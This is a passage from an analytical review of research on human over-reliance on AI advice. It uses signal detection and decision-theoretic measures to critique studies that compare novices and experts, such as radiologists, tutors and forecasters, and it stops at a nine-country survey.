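Over-reliance then has a stricter meaning, in which the user starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses this definition. It solves the problem of chance agreement, but the rate still has to be calculated with the right denominator. Out of 100 questions, there are 12 on which the novice starts out right and the AI is wrong, and 17 for the expert. If both switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it, the AI will mislead the novice on 6 questions and the expert on 8.5. The expert's over-reliance is higher as a share of all questions, but both have a rate of 50% as a share of the questions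 on which they could be misled.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no separate human judgment before the AI gives its advice, and that people may cling to an answer they have already given. Tejeda (2022) developed a statistical model that infers reliance without a first answer. A simpler correction uses a comparison group that works without AI. If, on questions the AI gets wrong, the novice gives the AI's answer 70% of the time and similar people without AI give that same answer 40% of the time, the novice's reliance is (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 50%. The same calculation for the expert, (57.5 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15), also gives 50%. The correction works only if people copy the AI as often on questions they would have got right as on those they would have got wrong.

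### When it makes sense to defer

Removing chance agreement does not make novices and experts comparable, because an AI that contradicts a novice is more likely to be right than one that contradicts an expert. The novice in the example disagrees with the AI on 44 questions, and the AI is right on 32 of them (73%). The expert disagrees with it on 29, and the AI is right on 12 (41%). If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, the general formula for two-option questions is:

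chance that the AI is right when they disagree = *a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is above 50% whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. If neither user can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the novice should switch to the AI's answer in every disagreement and the expert should never switch. The novice will then get 80% of the questions right instead of 60%, and the expert will stay at 85%. Schemmer and colleagues cite the same rule, that when an AI's errors have no recognizable pattern, people should always follow it if it is better than they are on average and never if it is worse.

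The novice and the expert both reason perfectly, and both know that the AI is right 80% of the time. In an experiment, the novice would still abandon every correct first answer that the AI contradicted, while the expert would abandon none, so the novice would over-rely on the AI without overtrusting it.

The weight of advice has the same problem. If the person and the AI make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

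best weight = (person's error variance) ÷ (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

A novice whose typical error is twice the AI's should give the AI's advice a weight of 0.8, while an expert who is as accurate as the AI should give it 0.5.

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. This describes a perfect outcome, but it is a poor test of judgment because the novice would fail it on 20 questions while using the best available strategy. A fairer test compares the user's chance of being right with the AI's on each question. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tries to estimate the user's chance by fitting a simple model to a few of the user's past decisions and letting the user correct the model.

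### Spotting wrong answers and being willing to accept them

Users usually have some idea of which AI answers look suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of bad outputs as a problem for signal detection theory, and Berger and colleagues use this approach to model how people take advice. The hit rate is now the share of correct AI outputs that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. The formula for *d′* stays the same, but it now measures how well the user tells correct outputs from wrong ones. A second number, the *response bias* or *c*, measures how willing the user is to accept outputs of either kind:

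*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The bias is negative for people who tend to accept outputs and positive for people who tend to reject them.

In the table, the AI is still right 80% of the time, and users who reject its answer choose the other option. The top two rows show a novice and an expert with the same bias but different sensitivity.

| | *d′* | *c* | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Final accuracy |
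|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.6 | −0.55 | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Expert | 1.6 | −0.55 | 91% | 40% | 85% |
| More suspicious novice | 0.6 | −0.05 | 64% | 40% | 63% |
| Novice with the best possible bias | 0.6 | −2.31 | over 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Expert with the best possible bias | 1.6 | −0.87 | 95% | 53% | 86% |

With equal bias, the novice accepts 60% of the wrong outputs and the expert 40%. But the novice also accepts fewer of the correct outputs, and fewer outputs overall (76% against 81%). If novices were simply more willing to accept what an AI tells them, they would accept more of both kinds. An experiment that reports only the response to wrong outputs can't distinguish greater willingness to accept outputs from a weaker ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones. The more suspicious novice accepts the same share of wrong outputs as the expert, but also rejects more than a third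 of the correct ones.

The original novice follows 60% of the wrong advice but would still do better by following more of the AI's advice overall. Accepting all of it would raise final accuracy from 72% to 80%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the same contradiction in published studies. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who trace the errors find that people lose points mostly by accepting wrong advice, and call this over-reliance.

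Response bias is not a direct measure of trust either. The bias that gives the highest accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and on how well the user can spot its mistakes:

best *c* = ln(share of outputs that are wrong ÷ share that are right) ÷ *d′*

When most outputs are right, users who are poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones should accept nearly all of them, because their suspicions are seldom worth acting on. We should therefore expect novices who reason well to be more accepting. Their greater acceptance is evidence of overtrust only if it exceeds what this reasoning justifies.

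In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people accepted the AI's answers too rarely. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, which means that people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and were reluctant to change their minds. The AI was right in more than 60% of the disagreements, so people would have done better on average even by switching every time.

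Berger and colleagues also split people in five of the datasets into thirds by their accuracy without AI. Low and high performers did not differ systematically in sensitivity or bias. This counts against the idea that less skilled people are generally more willing to accept AI advice. It does not show that less skilled people used the advice sensibly, because they had more to gain from it and should have accepted more. The evidence is also weaker than the number of decisions suggests, because each person in the deepfake dataset made only about ten, so luck must have put many people in the wrong third.

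Some changes to how an AI presents its advice do shift bias without improving sensitivity. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. But participants did not know this, and agreement between two sources is usually a sign that a conclusion is right.

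### A benchmark from decision theory

Guo and colleagues compare a person's reliance on an AI with that of an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. A person over-relies on the AI if this level is above the ideal reasoner's and under-relies if it is below, so following a wrong answer is not by itself over-reliance.

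They then compare four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple strategies, always using the AI's answers or always using one's own.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees both answers and all the information in the question, and chooses between the answers each time.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score an ideal reasoner could get while choosing the AI's answer as often as the real person does.
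- The *actual score* is what the person gets.

The *reliance loss*, the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, is the score lost by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that a person and an AI could gain by combining their answers.

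In the running example, suppose the questions contain enough clues for an ideal reasoner to tell who is right in every disagreement. The novice's benchmark is then 92 out of 100, because the novice and the AI are both wrong on eight questions. The baseline is 80. The ideal reasoner would choose the AI's answer in 32 of the 44 disagreements, a reliance level of 73%. The ideal level for the expert would be only 41%. The losses below are in points, before the division.

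| What the novice does in the 44 disagreements | Actual score | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in all 44 | 80 | 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Switches in 32, chosen at random | 74.5 | 92 | 0 | 17.5 |

A novice who always defers to the AI is over-relying on it by this definition. But if the same novice deferred only as often as is ideal, without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes, their score would drop by 5.5 points. Warning novices to trust an AI less can therefore make their decisions worse.

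The benchmark also sets a standard that novices may not be able to meet. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner takes in all the information perfectly, whereas a novice may not understand it. Someone who can't read an X-ray has less evidence than a radiologist looking at the same image. Reliance above the benchmark therefore doesn't prove overtrust, which depends on the evidence the user can interpret.

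Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments and found that how often people relied on the AI sometimes mattered very little. In one of the experiments, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people law school questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. The original study suggested that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than an ideal reasoner would have, but this barely lowered their performance, and following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

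The reanalysis probably overstates how much better people could have done. Guo and colleagues' main method treats every question's information as unique, which in effect lets the ideal reasoner know the answers in advance. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar questions, supported the same conclusions.

### Confidence in oneself

So far, the users in the example have known how accurate they are. Real users often don't, and whether they switch to the AI's answer depends on their confidence in both the AI and themselves. A novice who believes the AI is right 95% of the time, but that their own answers are right 97% of the time, will never switch. This novice overtrusts the AI by 15 percentage points but doesn't rely on it at all. An expert who judges the AI correctly but thinks their own accuracy is only 70% will switch every time, over-relying on the AI without overtrusting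 it.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied people's confidence in AI and in themselves by asking them to plan events such as a camping trip. In the first experiment, 200 participants could request an AI's suggestions, and they tended to do so when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

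If people who overrate themselves rely too much on their own answers, the Dunning–Kruger effect should make low scorers rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 online workers. Participants answered two batches of six logic questions with four options each. For each question, they gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and could then change their answer. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. Between the batches, about half received a tutorial that explained their mistakes on four other questions.

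He and colleagues grouped the participants by how their estimated scores on the first batch compared with their actual scores. The 101 people who had overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who had estimated it accurately and 50% for those who had underestimated it. The researchers concluded that overestimating one's own performance leads to under-reliance. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so trust doesn't easily explain the difference in behavior.

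The overestimators were also worse at resisting wrong advice. They kept 27% of their correct first answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with 67% among underestimators. Too much self-confidence would explain why people reject correct advice, but not why they give up correct answers of their own.

The way He and colleagues formed the groups can explain both findings. They calculated overestimation by subtracting each person's final score from their estimate, and they measured reliance on the same six questions. Suppose two people estimate that they got four right. On one question, both start with a wrong answer and see correct advice. One switches and gets four right, while the other doesn't and gets three. The person who rejected the advice counts as an overestimator, although the two were equally confident. Abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice has the same effect. The overestimators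 therefore include people who handled the advice badly, for whatever reason.

It also makes regression to the mean likely. Over the 12 questions, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If everyone had the same chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points. Many of the overestimators had probably just been unlucky on these questions, so we would expect them to do better on the next set regardless of what happened in between.

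The second batch is a partial check. The table covers the 87 people who misjudged their score on the first batch and then received the tutorial.

| | Underestimators, first batch | Underestimators, second batch | Overestimators, first batch | Overestimators, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
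| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |
| Switched after disagreement | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 68% | 70% | 60% | 57% |

The difference in accuracy shrank from 27 points to four, and the overestimators became better than the other group at keeping their correct answers. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators. Regression to the mean would produce the same convergence even if the tutorial had no effect. It would also lead people chosen for their poor self-estimates to estimate more accurately the next time, as these people did. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant effect on second-batch accuracy or reliance at the threshold they had set.

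The differences in how often people followed the AI persisted. In the second batch, 70% of the underestimators' final answers matched the AI's, compared with 57% of the overestimators'. With groups of 37 and 50 people, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Some people probably have a lasting tendency to follow AI advice more than others.

Even so, this doesn't show that overrating themselves makes people rely less on AI. The AI got 67% of the questions right, while participants averaged 57% with its help, so people who habitually followed it would tend to score higher. They would then be less likely to overestimate their scores, even if they were no less self-confident than others. He and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, and it fits how self-confidence should affect a decision to switch. But testing it requires a measure of self-confidence that doesn't depend on how people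 used the advice, such as estimates of their score on separate questions answered without AI.

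## Experiments that compare domain novices with experts

In most experiments that compare novices with experts, novices follow wrong AI advice more often. This doesn't by itself show that novices trust AI too much, because less skilled people are more likely to agree with a wrong answer by chance and have better reason to defer to the AI. To tell whether they do, we also need to know how skilled each group is, how accurately it answers the same questions without AI, and how many of the AI's mistakes it saw.

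### Tutors and online participants

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Both groups read a tutor's response to a student who had just solved a math problem, then judged whether the response was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't count. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers.

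Everyone first completed the same training module on effective praise. They then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In the other four, the language model GPT-4 labeled each response as effective or ineffective praise. The label appeared alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted words, or with both. In each AI condition, four of the 20 labels were wrong.

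| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the plain label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong, with the plain label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, with the plain label | 20.6% | 13.4% |

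Chen and colleagues report over-reliance of 66.0% and 75.5% for the two groups with the plain label. But the AI tended to fail on items that people also found hard, and both groups got more than half of those items wrong without any help. The label raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the online participants' by about 22. The researchers' overall averages for over-reliance also include the condition without AI, in which participants had no advice to follow.

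The difference between 14 and 22 points could easily be luck. Each person saw only four wrong labels per condition, and judging by the published figures, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. Averaging the four AI conditions gives a similar result, with 18 extra points for the tutors and 26 for the online participants.

Even if the difference is real, it can't be credited to skill, because without AI the tutors were no more accurate than the online participants. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 and none over 29, while the online participants averaged 39. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors may have been confident in their own expertise. That is plausible, but the difference would then reflect self-confidence rather than skill.

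The online participants also followed more of the AI's correct labels. With the plain label, the group averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 for both groups, so they were equally poor at telling right labels from wrong ones. The response bias *c* was −0.6 for the tutors and −0.9 for the online participants, meaning that the online participants were more willing to accept the AI's labels. This helped them because the AI was right 80% of the time, more often than they were. Both groups would have done better if they had accepted every label.

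### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Medicine offers a clearer contrast in skill, since specialists have years of training that other physicians lack. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

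The researchers called physicians "susceptible" if they accepted the wrong diagnosis both times, as 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians did. 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the other physicians rejected it both times. The rest accepted it once, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice on average and the other physicians about 62%.

Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the "susceptible" label is weak evidence about any individual. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both by luck. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39%. Both figures are close to the observed percentages, so the experiment provides little evidence that some physicians are a type who is always misled.

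Gaube and colleagues also report that radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. These appear to be percentage points, which would fit the reported spread of individual scores. The researchers scored answers by whether physicians agreed with the suggested diagnosis, so we can work out how often each group accepted advice.

| Share of advice accepted | Radiologists | Other physicians |
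|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| All advice | 80% | 72% |

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' summary of the study, reports that the less expert physicians over-relied on the AI more than the radiologists did. They accepted more of the wrong advice but less advice overall. Their *d′*, which measures how well they distinguished right from wrong advice, was about 0.4, compared with 1.3 for the radiologists, and their response bias was slightly less accepting (−0.5 against −0.65). The two groups of physicians therefore differed mainly in how well they judged advice, unlike the tutors and online participants, who differed in how willing they were to accept it.

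The same difference appears in how the physicians rated the quality of the advice, on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' ratings by 1.0 point and the other physicians' by only 0.4, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This supports Kruger and Dunning's prediction that people with less skill are worse at judging other people's work.

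The experiment is weaker evidence about trust in AI. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Physicians seem to have had trouble rejecting wrong advice regardless of its supposed source. The experiment also had no condition without advice, so some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own.

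*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that good advice could hardly improve their results. If the other physicians gained more from good advice, it may be because they had more room to improve.

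### Three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into the BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

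| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Bias towards suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The 79.7% is their accuracy when the suggestion was right, not their accuracy before they saw one, so neither figure measures how accurate they would have been on their own.

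Radiologists would be very unlikely to misclassify four out of five of these mammograms without help, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly misled them. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. If, without AI, the inexperienced readers would have got 40% of the 12 mammograms right and the very experienced readers 66%, then the wrong suggestions lowered both groups' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is an ordinary difference in skill.

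*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing baseline of readings without AI. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. They read each scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm on ten of the scans.

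The readers, from least to most experienced, were three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists, and three board-certified neuroradiologists. Each group gave 30 ratings of the false alarms without AI and 30 with it.

| | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated "certainly not an aneurysm", without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
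| False alarms rated "certainly not an aneurysm", with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Real aneurysms found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Real aneurysms found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The three groups rated the same spots almost identically without AI, so chance agreement can't explain this result. That makes it the best evidence among these experiments that inexperienced readers are more easily swayed by an AI's mistakes. But each level had only three people, so one unusually cautious resident could account for much of the change, and their 30 ratings are much weaker evidence than ratings from 30 people.

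The change also doesn't show that the residents overtrusted the software. They missed almost a third of the real aneurysms without it and none with it, so they had good reason to take its marks seriously. With the software, they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms instead of nine, but readers in the study overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was much worse than raising a false alarm.

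The radiologists may sometimes have followed the AI without believing it. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. If legal worries influence residents more than senior physicians, residents will follow more wrong advice even if they don't trust the AI more.

In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) tested 11 physicians and 10 medical students on children's forearm fractures, with wrong advice in three of 12 cases. They compared an AI that recommended a single diagnosis and treatment with one that gave feedback on the user's own ideas. According to the abstract, only novices tended to over-rely on the feedback system. But the effect of switching systems did not differ significantly between physicians and students, even on the cases with wrong advice (*p*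 = .21), and the researchers acknowledge that their study was too small.

### Whether experience predicts the effect of AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 140 radiologists, enough to look for differences among specialists. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each read some cases alone and some with probabilities from CheXpert, an AI model for reading X-rays. The researchers took the average estimate of five chest specialists as the truth and measured how far each answer was from it.

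Experience did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI. Yu and colleagues combined years of practice, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to sort radiologists by how much they were expected to benefit. Average error fell by 0.09 points in the group expected to benefit less and by 0.07 in the group expected to benefit more.

Individual radiologists did seem to respond differently. When the researchers split them by how much the AI had helped, the two halves differed by 0.83 points, even after a correction that pulls extreme results towards the average. But the results for the experience groups were imprecise, so the study could have missed a true difference between them of about half that size.

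The researchers also tested whether less accurate radiologists gained more. This comparison invites the same error as the Dunning–Kruger graph, because a radiologist's measured error without AI appears on both sides:

gain from AI = error without AI − error with AI

Because of regression to the mean, radiologists who were unlucky without AI will seem to gain from it even if it has no effect. If luck is independent of skill and of the AI's true effect, the slope of gain on error without AI will be:

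(covariance of true gain and true error + variance of luck) ÷ (variance of true error + variance of luck)

Luck in the numerator creates a false link between low skill and large gains. Yu and colleagues removed this link with *split sampling*, which uses different cases to measure skill and gain. They took a radiologist's error on one case without AI, subtracted the radiologist's average error with AI, and compared the result with the radiologist's average error on all the other cases without AI. They repeated this for every case, and used this procedure for the radiologists who saw each case only once. Split sampling works like the second test score in Feld and colleagues' study.

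Luck in the bottom half has the opposite effect and flattens the slope. Yu and colleagues corrected for this separately by estimating how much of the variation in measured skill was noise. Correcting only the bottom half makes the false link stronger. Without split sampling, the correction raised the slope from 0.309 to 0.357, and both figures were highly significant. With split sampling, the slope was no longer statistically significant.

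A researcher who skipped this step would have reported that weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, describes several studies in which less experienced readers gained more. Those comparisons avoid this error because they group readers by years of practice, but many of the groups contained only one reader.

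Yu and colleagues' result counts against a simple rule that experience determines whether AI helps or harms radiologists. It doesn't show that they all relied on the AI equally. A radiologist who ignored the AI and one who followed its good and bad advice alike could both have no change in accuracy. The participants were all radiologists, so the study doesn't show how a medical student or a patient would respond.

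The AI's largest mistakes did mislead the radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 16.8 points, but this happened in only 371 of more than 176,000 readings. To test whether novices rely more on wrong advice, researchers would have to compare this increase between more and less skilled radiologists.

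### Experts who ignore good advice

Experts can also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events. They then saw advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or other people, and could change their answers.

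The professionals gave the advice considerably less weight than the other participants did. They discounted human advice as well as algorithmic advice, so they were not especially suspicious of algorithms. Their forecasts were less accurate than the other participants' when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made experts' forecasts less accurate. The evidence that experts and novices used the advice differently is convincing, but the evidence for the loss of accuracy depends on three events. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for a forecast of 50% and 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

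| Event | Advised probability | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| Britain formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice on sanctions scored very badly, so anyone who ignored it probably benefited. If the sanctions had come three days later, the same advice would have scored 0.03. Because the comparison depends so heavily on a few days, it is weak evidence about whether experts generally do worse by discounting advice.

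The definition of expertise is also loose. The professionals counted as experts because they worked in national security, but they made forecasts for their jobs only somewhat more often than the other participants (3.7 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale), and only two of the four questions concerned their field. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online participants.

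*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar tendency among skilled players in a question-answering competition. They missed useful AI help on 3.9% of opportunities, while the AI misled them on 1.7%. If these are shares of the same set of questions, the difference may only mean that the AI was right more often than wrong, so players had more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The study also had no novice group, so it can't show that expertise caused the players' caution.

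### Language models and self-rated experts

Advice in the radiology studies was usually a diagnosis, a probability or a mark on a scan, whereas chatbots also give reasons for their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

An experiment with radiology residents suggests that people sometimes follow a language model against their own judgment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that when a model's estimate of breast cancer risk was wrong, residents changed the patient's care to fit it in 19.4% of the readings where they had put the image in the correct BI-RADS category. An inability to read the images therefore can't be the whole explanation. Finding out whether senior radiologists would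 do the same requires a comparison group.

Two other experiments from 2026 compare people by expertise, but both rely on self-reports. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, read advice from a language model and could then change their choice. The researchers classed the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest as experts.

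The AI gave about half of the participants advice on every decision. It withheld advice from the others on two of the earlier decisions, a practice called *abstention*. The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

| | Self-rated experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI always gave advice | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| AI sometimes abstained | 53.3% | 68.1% |

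The 35-point gap when the AI always gave advice is large, but it can't show over-reliance, because the advice was never wrong. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. If participants had already chosen a good option, the AI recommended the other, so switching neither helped nor hurt. If they had chosen a bad option, switching was the right decision.

Wolczynski and colleagues adjusted for the quality of participants' initial choices, since self-rated experts might have accepted less advice because they started with better ones. They also adjusted for initial confidence and time spent on the question. After these adjustments, when the AI always gave advice, the odds that a self-rated expert would accept it were about a third of the odds for other participants. This fits the idea that people who think highly of their own ability defer less, whether or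 not they are right about it.

The gap also depended on whether the AI had always given advice. When it had sometimes abstained, self-rated experts accepted more of its later advice, and the gap shrank to 15 points. Other participants accepted slightly less, but that drop was small enough to be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the change among self-rated experts to the effort of repeatedly weighing an AI's advice against their own judgment.

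Self-rated expertise is an especially poor substitute for skill in this debate, because the Dunning–Kruger effect itself shows that the two are only loosely related. If they correlate at 0.3, the 30% of people who rate themselves highest will be only about half a standard deviation more skilled, on average, than everyone else. Selecting the 30% with the most actual skill would give a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. Grouping people by self-ratings therefore hides most of any effect of skill and can lead researchers to mistake effects of confidence for effects of skill.

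Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The researchers compared the 152 participants who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group seemed more easily influenced, but Rahman and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one.

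The researchers chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, so following the AI was not a mistake in this experiment. Every participant had invested in stocks before, so even the "lower-expertise" group contained no complete novices.

In the main experiment, 59% of people changed their rankings when the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, compared with 35% when it did not. Yet this tailoring did not lead people to rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy or more likely to be correct, which is another reason not to equate influence with trust. If less experienced investors do move further towards an AI's recommendation, it may be because they find its arguments more useful or hold weaker opinions of their own.

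In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues measured expertise with only one question, on which participants rated from 1 to 5 how familiar they were with assessing used-car prices. That rating may be adequate for a statistical adjustment, but it can't be used to determine who would have priced the cars better without AI.

### How the studies compare

The table grades each comparison on its skill measure, baseline, number of AI errors and benchmark. A good skill measure separates people by tested ability or substantial training in the task. A good baseline records their answers to the same or equivalent questions without AI. The number of AI errors counts only those each participant could have followed, and a larger number makes it easier to tell a person's habits from luck. The benchmark defines how much reliance would have been sensible, given each group's skill and what its members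 could know about the AI.

| Study | Skill measure | No-AI baseline | AI errors per person | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Poor: job, with no difference in unaided accuracy | Good | Fair: 4 per AI condition, 16 in all | Partial: accuracy of the AI alone |
| Gaube and colleagues | Good: medical specialty | None | Poor: 2 | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Fair: level of experience | None | Good: 12 | None |
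| Kim and colleagues | Good: training and unaided accuracy, but 3 people per level | Good: same scans | Good: 10 scans with false alarms | None |
| de Vries and colleagues | Fair: physicians against students, 21 people in all | None | Poor: 3 | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Good: experience and unaided error, but only radiologists | Good | Varied: the AI's real errors, few of them large | None |
| Logg and colleagues | Fair: job, with two of four questions in the field | Good: first estimates | Poor: 1 forecast badly wrong | Partial: accuracy of the advice |
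| Wolczynski and colleagues | Poor: self-rating | Good: first choices | None | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Poor: self-rating | Good: first rankings | None: no correct answer | None |

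## Whether experience with AI or knowledge of AI reduces overtrust

The comparisons so far mostly sorted people by their skill in a subject. An expert in a subject may still be an AI novice, so whether AI novices overtrust AI more is a separate question. Experience with AI could reduce overtrust or increase it. Regular users who can recognize an AI's mistakes will notice more of them over time, but users who can't check its answers may see only a long run of apparent successes.

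### A survey experiment in nine countries

The best-known evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether airplanes belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten more airplanes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

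Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of "AI background" that runs from 0 to 1:

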